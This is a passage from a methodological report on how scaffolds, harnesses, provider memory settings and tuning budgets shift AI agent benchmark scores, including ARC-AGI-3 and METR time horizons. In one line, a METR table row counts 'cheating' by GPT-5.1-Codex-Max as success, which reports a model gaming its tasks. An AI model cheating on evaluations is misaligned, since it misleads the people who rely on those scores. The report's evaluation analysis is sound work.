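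The tasks also matter. SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to existing software, which is close to what people use Claude Code for, while METR's tasks also cover machine learning and cybersecurity. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that how much the scaffold matters depends on the benchmark, and that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. Two scaffolds with the same average may therefore suit different work. Even benchmarks of similar work can give different results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, and for two of the models accuracy barely changed between scaffolds. Only one of the six comparisons for those two models was significant, a difference of 1.7 points for Kimi K3.

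SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its value as a test of leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, and Epoch AI labels it flawed. A model that has memorized a solution may need less help from its scaffold, so scaffold effects measured on this benchmark may differ in size on new tasks.

Studies also summarise their results in different ways. Starace's 28 points and Epoch's 15% are the largest effects each found. Chance tends to inflate the largest effect in a study, while an average over many models can hide large effects on a few of them. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits every guest. Among the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, differences between models accounted for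 95.7% of the variation in scores and differences between scaffolds for 0.4%. The remaining 4% came from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and from chance.

The scaffold's share of the variation looks small because the models' average scores ranged so widely, from 19% to 62%. Among the five strongest models, the scaffold accounted for 16.5% of the variation. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. Differences like these are more useful for comparing two close models than the variance shares, which mostly reflect the gap between strong and weak models.

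Scaffolds can also change what models write in their final answers, so results depend on the grading rules. On the restaurant task in *ShellBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts in Codex only because its answer didn't name the files it had used. This happened in one of nine attempts in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues removed the grading criteria about sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth to first among the scaffolds. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, which ranked first under the original criteria, but only a hundredth of a point ahead of Pi.

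Small samples make some effects look larger than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. The same model's scores differed by up to 27 points, or four tasks, between scaffolds. But when the researchers repeated one combination under identical settings, its score changed by 13 points, or two tasks, so at least part of the 27-point difference could be noise.

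It is also unclear which models are most sensitive to the scaffold. Epoch finds that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, but Starace's results on harder questions do not fit that pattern. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models in seven scaffolds, the result depends on how success is measured. Weaker models varied more between scaffolds on one measure, with a correlation of −0.73 between average score and variation, but the correlation was only +0.16 when success was the percentage of tasks that earned full credit. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the strongest models will score the same in any competent scaffold.

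The studies agree more about how scaffolds affect token use and running time. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by no more than 8 points but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, likewise found a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time. Higher token use can lower scores when the inference budget is tight. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with similar accuracy. Under a cap of 2 million tokens, it would probably have scored much higher in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent.

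These results justify a check before any close comparison. An evaluator can run each model in a second competent scaffold on a sample of tasks, read the transcripts where the results differ most, and fix technical faults. Reproducing a published score helps confirm that a commercial product works properly in the test system. The Center for AI Safety did this for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 in Codex.

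### The same tools, native tools or none

Changing the scaffold usually changes the tools as well. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Pi gave the model four tools, Claude Code gave it 21, and DeepSeek Harness gave it 26. As Koc and colleagues acknowledge, a comparison of complete scaffolds doesn't show whether the prompt, the tools or the rest of the software caused a difference. Evaluators who want more control can choose the tools separately.

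| Tools provided | What the evaluator controls | What can still differ | What a comparison with people requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every model | The actions available | How familiar each model is with the tools | Equivalent tools for the people |
| Each model's native tools | Little beyond the task | What the tools can do and which information they reach | A separate check that no tool gives a model help that people lacked |
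| None | Everything outside the model call | How well each model works without tools | People who also work unaided |

*InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, strictly controlled which tools the model could use. It switched off the built-in tools for files, commands, planning and subagents in the scaffold Deep Agents, leaving only five operations on records, and offered the same five in another scaffold, Pi. This makes the available actions equal, but it also removes features that may be the reason for using a particular scaffold, so a low score shows little about the full product.

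Identical tools may also be more familiar to some models than to others. For example, one editing tool may replace a passage of text with another, while a second applies a list of changes. Both can make the same repair, but they require different formats. A model trained to use one format may make errors in the other, much as Kimi did with OpenHands' editor.

Epoch AI gives models several ways to do the same work on SWE-bench Verified. Its standard scaffold includes a command line, an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style tool for applying changes. Epoch chose these tools because they are associated with the two leading interfaces for coding models and other developers often adopt them. OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.1 get OpenAI's native versions of the command-line and editing tools. This is a reasonable compromise, because all the models can still read, edit and run the same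 files. It may slightly disadvantage models from developers that use neither style.

The editing format may matter less when the model can fall back on a command line. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, mini-SWE-agent offered only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode, another open coding agent, added special tools for reading, searching and editing. Accuracy for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 was similar with or without these tools. A single command-line tool may be a fair common setting for strong coding models, though this evidence comes from two models and one benchmark.

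Native tools need more care when they bring in outside information. Starace's two planning scaffolds both offered "web search", but the software used each provider's own search service where one was available. A model might therefore score higher because its provider's search engine found a better page. Researchers comparing models should give every model the same search results or no search. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks the network and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution, so that models can't look up the answers.

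Removing all tools gives the tightest control and can suit a test of knowledge or mental arithmetic. On an agent task, however, it changes what the test measures, and the score would be a poor guide to how well the model does the job in practice. A model without tools could suggest a repair to the login program if the prompt included the code, but it couldn't search the project, run the tests or correct its own mistake.

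Tool access also affects comparisons with people. According to METR's page on time horizons, the professionals whose times METR uses generally receive the same instructions and "affordances" as the agents. Suppose people took two hours to do a task without internet access, and an evaluator later gives a model web search. If the model finds most of the solution online, its success doesn't show that it can do a task that takes people two hours under the same conditions. The evaluator would have to time people again with web search or withhold it from the model.

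A model's native editing tool is less of a problem when comparing models with people, because people can also work in an editor they know. Both should be able to change the same files and reach the same information. Subagents and parallel proposals are harder to match, since one person can't work on several things at once. An evaluator can still allow them if the question is whether an AI system can finish the job, but should state that the human time comes from one person working alone.

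## Using the provider's own settings

METR found no clear gain from running two models in their developers' own coding products. But on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, using a provider's own features changed scores enormously. These features control how much information a model retains between moves, and they led to a 2026 dispute between OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, over which settings make a fair test.

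### The games and the shared interface

The foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. On each turn the model sees the grid and takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. It has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then apply what it learned on the easy early levels to the harder ones. There are 25 public games and two private sets of 55 each. The foundation tests commercial models on one of the private sets, which it calls semi-private because the games have to pass through the companies' servers.

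A level's score depends on how many actions the model took, compared with the median person who finished that level:

level score = (median person's actions ÷ model's actions)²

The score for a level is the median person's action count divided by the model's, squared. A model that takes 20 actions where the median person takes 10 therefore scores 25%. Efficient play can score slightly more than 100% on a level, and later levels count for more. The run stops if the model uses five times the median number of actions, and a level finished right at that limit scores 4%. A model that forgets a rule and doubles its actions while rediscovering it loses three-quarters of the credit.

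On the official leaderboard, every model gets the same short instruction and no added tools. The model is told to win and that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. The foundation compares the model to a person who walks into a testing centre without having heard of the games. It wants to measure the model's general ability, not the human ingenuity that went into software for these particular games.

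It also had evidence that such software doesn't generalise. It hired researchers to build harnesses (its word for scaffolds) around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without one of these harnesses and 97.1% with it. In another game, the model scored 0% either way.

This is a good argument against software designed for the games. It is much weaker against features that a provider built for all its customers and every kind of task, and OpenAI's complaint was about such features.

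### Two memory settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

The best official score was 0.5% when the benchmark came out. On July 24, 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered an explanation. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, though Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for about 42 grids.

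Suppose that on turn 10, after a lot of reasoning, Sol works out that a gate opens only from the left. If its reply contains only its next move, the conclusion is lost by turn 11, and Sol has to infer the rule again from the moves it can see. By about turn 55 it can't do that either, because the grids from turn 10 are gone too.

OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its own Responses interface, with these differences:

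| | Official harness in July | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning after each action | Discarded | Retained |
| Oldest messages when the conversation is too long | Dropped | Summarised (compaction) |
| Length limit | 175,000 characters | 175,000 tokens |

According to OpenAI, the different units for the limit matter little because most of the text consists of grids, in which each character is one token. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while its output tokens fell to about a sixth of the earlier number, partly because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

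Because of the square, Sol's score would nearly triple if it finished the same levels with 41% fewer actions, so the increase does not mean that it solved three times as many levels. Sol did get further in at least one game, though, finishing all six levels when no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, but they compare the same model on the same games, so they are fairly good evidence that the official settings lowered Sol's score. They are poor evidence that Sol is better than Opus 5, the claim that The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes to OpenAI, because Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games with the official harness.

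The foundation's documents don't make clear which set of games is easier. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as significantly harder. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, with lower expected scores. Sol's two official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, are consistent with the paper's description. If other models also score higher on the public games, comparing the 38.3% with Opus 5's score favors Sol.

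François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded the foundation, mostly accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings if every customer can use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but found it acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

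People also disagreed about whether the shared interface was equal, because ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older OpenAI-style completions format that lacked features already available in Claude's interface. If it did, the official comparison favoured Anthropic, even though the games and instructions were the same.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's next model with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness is the shared interface, in which the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long conversations.

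| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

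The two most-quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best of six runs in each harness, and they come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the adapter added 36 to 81 points.

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness with it set to "max". Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the adapter. Someone who tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have concluded that success on these games depends heavily on how long the model thinks before each move.

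The "none" row also leaves it unclear which feature produced the 61.5-point gain. If Astra really produces no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter has none to preserve, and the gain must come from something else, perhaps from how the adapter manages the record of the game, including compaction. That is a guess, because providers define their own effort labels and "none" may not mean that the model does no hidden reasoning.

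Higher effort often cost less. In the adapter, the cost fell with every step up in effort, and in the Standard harness, "max" cost about half as much as "none". This is probably because a model that thinks longer needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request containing the long conversation. An evaluator who chose low effort to save money would have paid more for a worse score. Even the cheapest Standard run cost more than the most expensive adapter run, so equal spending would not have closed the gap.

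One odd result in the table is that Astra did much worse at "low" than at "none" in the Standard harness. This may be a real quirk of the model or it may be chance, because each ARC Prize result comes from a single run. For the same reason, the difference between 99.9% and 98.6% in the adapter means little. The difference between the harnesses is less likely to be chance, since it is large and goes the same way in all six rows.

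ARC Prize also reported that the adapter was about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. Those figures cover 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, across the public and semi-private sets. If Astra played all 80 games at all six levels, that is about a third of the 480 combinations, and probably the easier third.

Astra's Standard score is comparable with Sol's only if the Standard harness stayed the same between July and September. The foundation's descriptions leave some doubt about that. In April, the foundation already told models in its instruction that their whole reply would carry over. In July, OpenAI described a harness that kept brief notes but eventually dropped old messages. In September, ARC Prize described one that lets the model keep chosen notes "throughout the environment". This may be the same harness described differently,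 or the notes may now survive when older messages are dropped, which would help every model tested since.

ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the guide to the open-source software, does not mention a change. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a scoring change on April 14, but that was before either model's result. The history of the public code should settle the question, though readers would not need to check it if each score were published with a version number.

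### The $10,000 cap

All 12 Astra runs cost more than ARC Prize allows. The foundation's policy caps each run, including semi-private runs, at $10,000. The cheapest Astra run cost $17,332 and the most expensive almost $50,000. The policy links to the Astra results, so the foundation must have edited it during or after those runs and kept the cap.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a similar problem. The Astra announcement sends readers there for the full results, but the leaderboard's notes, which explain both harnesses, limit the display to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize had the same note on the page in June, so it was probably left over. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had already put the cost of testing a frontier model at high reasoning effort on the full set at tens of thousands of dollars.

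A leftover rule can still distort a comparison if the evaluator applies it to only some models. If the foundation had stopped Astra's runs at $10,000 and counted the unfinished games as failures, the best Standard score would have fallen from 62.7% to about 24%, and the best adapter score from 99.9% to about 53%, assuming the cost was spread evenly over the games. The documents don't explain why Astra was exempt or state whether the cap has kept another model off the leaderboard.

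The rest of the policy is more helpful. The foundation calculates costs from public retail prices, so its figures are close to what a customer would pay. It leaves tools such as code execution off by default, lists any exceptions in its configuration files and publishes replays of the games. It takes donations from AI companies but promises that donors get no say in what it tests or how.

### The case for each harness

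ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions. The harness gives the model everything it needs to solve the game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the game under these conditions. The approach also protects developers with small engineering teams, because no provider can raise its score by building better memory features.

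One objection is that the shared interface is harder on the model than on the people it is compared with. ARC Prize tries to test humans and AI systems the same way, and the foundation's testers had no scratch pad. But a person still remembers at move 11 what they worked out at move 10, while Sol in July lost any conclusion it had not put in its reply.

A defender of the shared interface can fairly answer that Sol was free to write its conclusions down. The instruction told it that its whole reply would carry over, and a capable agent might be expected to make use of that. But OpenAI trains its models in conversations that retain their private reasoning, so Sol may never have needed the habit. A model trained without retained reasoning would lose less in the Standard harness, whatever its ability at the games.

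OpenAI argues that its models use retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, so turning them off tests a system that few of its customers use. The settings contain no knowledge of the games, and any developer can switch them on. OpenAI adds that it had also traced an earlier surprisingly low score to a harness that dropped reasoning.

This is a persuasive reason to publish an adapter result. But OpenAI also recommends that people who compare models rely on tests that use its settings. That advice doesn't specify what settings Claude or Gemini should get, and OpenAI benefits if evaluators adopt its best settings while leaving rivals on a generic interface. The advice also doesn't suit every buyer, because a firm whose own software calls the model without these features will get something closer to the Standard result.

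OpenAI had the stronger argument on the narrower question of what Sol could do. Discarding a model's reasoning after every move looks more like a fault in the setup than a neutral condition, because the model was trained to rely on that reasoning. Despite its faults, the Standard harness is still the safer basis for judging which model is better until other providers' models have had comparable runs with their own features. ARC Prize now intends to report both results and label the harness each time.

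### What the evaluator no longer controls

A provider's settings usually change several things at once. The settings behind OpenAI's 25-point gain for Sol combine retained reasoning, compaction, a differently measured length limit and a new interface. An evaluator could separate the effects of the two main features, retained reasoning and compaction, with four runs: one with neither, one with each alone and one with both. If retained reasoning alone added 15 points, compaction alone added 5 and both together added 25, the remaining 5 points would come from using them together. The public games are suitable for this test because leaked answers matter less when comparing settings on one model than when ranking models.

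The evaluator also sees less of the model's reasoning. In the Standard harness, a model's notes are visible, and ARC Prize quotes some in which Astra tracked objects and planned moves in a compressed, code-like shorthand. ARC Prize says it doesn't see the reasoning that the adapter carries forward. Replays still show every move, but they don't show whether the model understood a rule, made a lucky guess, or recognised the game from its training.

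The shared interface doesn't fully solve this. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that a model might be using its provider's tools behind the interface, where the foundation can't see them. A provider could also move useful features behind the interface, and the model would then have them even in a Standard run. The paper expects the best general ideas from outside harnesses to move behind the interface too, much as step-by-step prompting led to reasoning models.

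A model tested with its provider's own settings may have no matching run from a rival. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 before it published results for two harnesses and, because time was short, only at high effort. It reports a single score, 30.16%. Astra's 99.9% is its best result across six effort levels and used features that Opus 5 may not have had, so comparing the two scores would favor Astra. Astra's Standard score at high effort, 54.8%, is a closer match and is about 25 points higher than Opus 5's. Even that comparison assumes that the harness didn't change and that "high" means something similar at both companies.

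Astra's 12 runs cost about $358,000 in total at retail prices, so matching runs for three similarly priced rivals would cost more than a million dollars, a lot for a nonprofit. The foundation could save money by running each model in both harnesses at only one or two effort levels. It would also have to decide what counts as an equivalent adapter for a provider that offers compaction but no retained reasoning, or for an open-weight model served by several hosts.

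Astra already scores 99% in the adapter, so the games could not show which model was better if a rival matched it. The Standard harness leaves more room to tell strong models apart, but partly because it makes the games harder in a way that has little to do with the puzzles.

Finally, the provider decides which features exist and how they work, and it has more say than other companies over how evaluators use them. According to The Decoder, Chollet described repeated discussions with OpenAI about the right way to test its models, especially about compaction. ARC Prize warns providers in its policy not to use its evaluations to improve their models step by step, and there is no sign that OpenAI was able to do that here. But a developer with the staff to investigate a low score and argue about the settings is more likely to get them corrected than one without such staff.

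The provider also chooses which results to announce. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.99%. The first figure matches the foundation's adapter run at "max" effort, and the second is close to its slightly better run at "high", but neither is the Standard score.

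According to the same article, Fortune magazine found that OpenAI changed five other figures after publication. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78%, and finally to 83%. A revised hacking score for Sol came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Some of the edits helped Anthropic. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, scaffold and run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift just before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

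### Comparing scores across harnesses

The comparison that spread furthest in the press set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Astra had the Provider Adapter and Sol had the official harness of July. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the difference. The 92.1 points between the two scores split into a difference between the models and a difference between the harnesses:

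99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7)

92.1 = 54.9 + 37.2

Assuming the Standard harness did not change, Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points under common settings. The other 37.2 points of the headline lead, about 40% of it, come from moving Astra to the adapter. Astra's lead is still very large without them, so the headline had the right winner, but the same mistake could have reversed the order of two models with closer scores.

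The fairest test of Sol and Astra as OpenAI deploys them would run both in the foundation's adapter. Sol's only published score with retained reasoning and compaction is the 38.3% it got on the public games in OpenAI's own version of the harness. If Sol scored about the same on the semi-private games in the foundation's adapter, Astra would lead by about 62 points. In the official harness, Sol did worse on the semi-private games than on the public ones, so the lead might well be larger.

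Makers of other software have published similar comparisons. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5 in the company's own harness, compared with the model's official 30.16%. The higher score is almost certainly from the public set, because the post mentions 25 games, the size of that set, and the foundation restricts access to the private games. Opus 5 could also write and run programs, which official runs don't allow. There is no sign that the foundation verified the company's score.

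Such tools can make a real difference. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote map readers, route planners and small libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

Tools alone don't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's own adaptation of the agent software OpenClaw had memory and code tools but scored only 5.2% on the public games, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The foundation has also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. A near-perfect public score could therefore reflect a capable model, useful tools or prior knowledge of the games. The Strands result doesn't show how Opus 5 would do with the same tools on the private games.

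## Tuning each system and checking for under-elicitation

OpenAI had engineers who could work out why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 and find settings that helped it. A model that gets less tuning may score lower for that reason alone. One remedy is to give each system the same amount of tuning, measured in trials, hours of an engineer's time or calls by an automatic optimiser, even if the systems end up with different settings. Evaluators tune each system on a development set, then test it once on fresh tasks.

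### How the number of trials changes a ranking

Machine learning researchers faced similar choices long before they tested agents. MLPerf, an industry benchmark of how fast hardware trains and runs AI models, has a closed division, where every entrant uses the same model, and an open division, where entrants may change it. These roughly match resource-equivalent and provider-optimised settings, respectively.

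*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) compared two programs that sort sentences by how positive they are. One used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and the other used a neural network. Each program got 50 trials, with settings chosen at random before training. The best logistic regression usually beat the best neural network when there were fewer than about 10 trials, but the neural network won with more. A researcher who stopped after five trials would probably have reached the opposite conclusion from one who stopped after 40.

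Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the expected best score for each number of trials. If V is the score of a single random trial, the expected best of n trials is:

expected best = sum over every score v of v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The best of n trials scores at most v only if every trial does, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n fall below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v.

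Suppose randomly chosen settings give a system any score between 40 and 60 with equal probability. The expected best score after n trials is then 40 + 20 × n/(n + 1), which is 50 after one trial, 56 after four and 59 after 19. If a tester gives one system 19 trials and an identical system only one, the first will score about 9 points higher on average. This lead will persist in a final test on fresh tasks because the first system really does have better settings, so removing it requires equal tuning.

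A tester who has already done unequal tuning can sometimes repair the comparison. Suppose one system scored 42, 48, 53 and 57 in four trials with random settings. The formula gives an expected best score of 53.1 for two trials, which the tester can compare with the result of a system that had only two. The method can't predict what more trials would have found. It also assumes that the tester chose settings at random, whereas an engineer uses each result to choose the next settings. Dodge and colleagues call this kind of manual search the least reproducible, because different people make different decisions.

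Hours of work are a rough measure of tuning effort, because an engineer who has used Claude every day for a year will probably get more from an hour with Claude than from an hour with an unfamiliar model. Counting trials avoids that problem, but a trial that changes one word of a prompt is worth less than one that replaces the agent's memory system. The starting point also matters, because a model that starts in its developer's own product keeps the benefit of the tuning its developer has already done.

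In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR gave a rough account of its elicitation work, with OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet receiving the most, about two to three engineer-weeks each. METR called its results a reasonable lower bound and said that some models might be more capable than they appeared. That description is sound for each score on its own, but when comparing models, readers should note that the bounds for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably tighter than the rest.

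### Equal calls can buy unequal tuning

An automatic optimiser makes tuning effort easier to count. GEPA, for example, runs a model on sample tasks, uses a language model to revise the prompt based on the results, and tests the new prompt on separate tasks. When its developers compared it with a rival optimiser in *GEPA* (2025), they recorded how many runs the rival used on each benchmark and capped GEPA at the same number. The totals matched within about 10%.

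Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured the effect of different tuning budgets. They used GEPA to tune prompts for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

| Calls | Score |
|---|---|
| 600 | .40 |
| 2,400 | .53 |
| 16,700 | .57 |

The first 1,800 extra calls added 13 points, and the next 14,300 added 4. But the .57 is the best of three runs with 16,700 calls, and the other two scored .41 and .40. With 600 calls, GEPA had returned the starting prompt unchanged, so the two lower-scoring runs finished about where they began. Scores from different testing sessions aren't strictly comparable, but the similarity is still a concern. An evaluator who tuned two identical systems once each with this larger budget could find them 16 points apart. Equal effort makes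 the comparison fair only on average, so a tester needs to repeat the tuning several times and report how much the results vary.

When every system gets the same small tuning budget, tuning may leave the prompts unchanged. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs with 250 calls used every call and returned the five-word starting prompt. With 1,000 calls, only 5% did. The paper promotes a rival optimiser, BudgetAPO, which it reports gained as much from 250 calls as GEPA did from 1,000. An evaluator who gave every system 250 GEPA calls could truthfully report equal tuning while mostly comparing untuned systems.

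Equal calls also don't mean equal tokens. Spangher and colleagues gave GEPA and their own optimiser the same number of calls on HotpotQA, but GEPA generated about 70 million characters and theirs about 46 million. *Adaptive-GEPA* (2026) warns that one of its comparisons matched the number of scored calls but not the computation, tokens or time. Both examples compare optimisers, but the same thing can happen between models if the model under test also writes the new prompts, because some models write more than others.

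Tuning can make a system worse. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly revise their own scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks. In one version, the models never learned whether their answers were correct. After the same number of rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 had risen from 69.9% to 71.4%, while GPT-5.4 had fallen from 75.3% to 69.7%, going from 5.4 points ahead to 1.7 behind. These are averages of two runs, so part of the change may be chance, but the procedure was also flawed because it always used the last scaffold, even if an earlier one was better. An evaluator should keep the original settings among the candidates and choose between them on the development set.

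If each model does its own tuning, no engineer can favour one of them. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tried this on ARC-AGI-3. Each model started from the same simple coding setup, built a complete scaffold, tried it on five development games and revised it twice. Across 27 attempts, the results ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Even when a scaffold scored well, revising it sometimes failed to help on other games or broke something that had worked. This approach gives every model the same opportunity, but the score depends on the model's skill at software engineering as well as at the games.

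### Tuning to the test

In the invented example, some settings were better than others. Suppose instead that a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks, and every prompt has the same true success rate of 50%. Each measured score will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 59%. The tester may publish that score, but the winning prompt will average 50% on new tasks. Giving every system 20 trials makes this error similar for all of them, but every published score is still too high. The tester can remove the error by scoring each system's winning prompt on new tasks.

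The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests splitting a benchmark three ways. Evaluators explore by hand with two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% of the rest and keep 20–30% for the final score. They should record every change they try, including those they discard, and never look at the final tasks while tuning.

The split makes the final score less precise. On a 100-task benchmark, it leaves about 25 tasks for the final score. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the test could distinguish only models whose scores are far apart. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks matters more. For a small benchmark, it may be better to tune on a similar public one and keep all the original tasks for the final test, although settings that work on one benchmark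 may not suit the other.

Automatic tuning makes this mistake easy to commit on a large scale. Wang and colleagues found that earlier studies had revised scaffolds using the same tasks and correctness tests that later produced the published scores. They repeated the procedure with three models and compared it with making several attempts. The models averaged 67.6% on the first attempt with the original scaffold and 69.7% with the revised one. Counting a task as solved if any attempt during the five rounds of revision succeeded raises the figure to 79.0%, but five attempts with the original scaffold gave 82.0%, so most of the apparent improvement came from making more attempts. On tasks not used for tuning, the revised scaffolds gave only limited gains.

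With the same scaffold, built at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the ARC-AGI-3 game TR87 and 0% on another game, BP35. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the researchers worked from three other games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The paper cites the results as evidence that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, but neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the games the researchers had. The scaffold transferred almost perfectly to one new game and not at all to another, so a final test needs many different tasks that the scaffold's developers haven't seen.

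### Checks for under-elicitation

Even with equal tuning, a fault in the setup can hold one system back. In July 2025, as part of its *Science of Evaluations* series, the UK's AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments that includes steps for finding such faults. Under the protocol, researchers should set a baseline, choose the type of analysis in advance and run a pilot study. They must keep tuning data separate from test data. They should also fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help.

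Researchers at the AI Security Institute report failed attempts as well as successful ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. In a comparison, those records are also needed to count how many settings a team tried for each model. The institute describes current methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models, and treats parts of the checklist as evolving norms.

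METR used several of these checks in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then checked whether that estimate was far too low.

| Version of the estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both of these changes | about 5 h 15 min |
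| Codex scaffold, on a different selection of tasks | under 1 h |

The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so only the Codex result falls outside it.

The easiest check is to run a public benchmark and compare the score with one reported by the developer or another evaluator, as CAISI did in a comparison of US and Chinese models. A large shortfall suggests a fault in the software or at the hosting company. The network recommends doing this with the exploratory tasks, but two to five tasks are enough to detect only a breakdown, because the score of a model that solves 60% of tasks has a standard error of 22 percentage points on a sample of five. Even an exact match on a large sample shows only that the setup performs as well as the developer's did on that benchmark. The developer may have under-elicited its own model or tuned it to the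 test.

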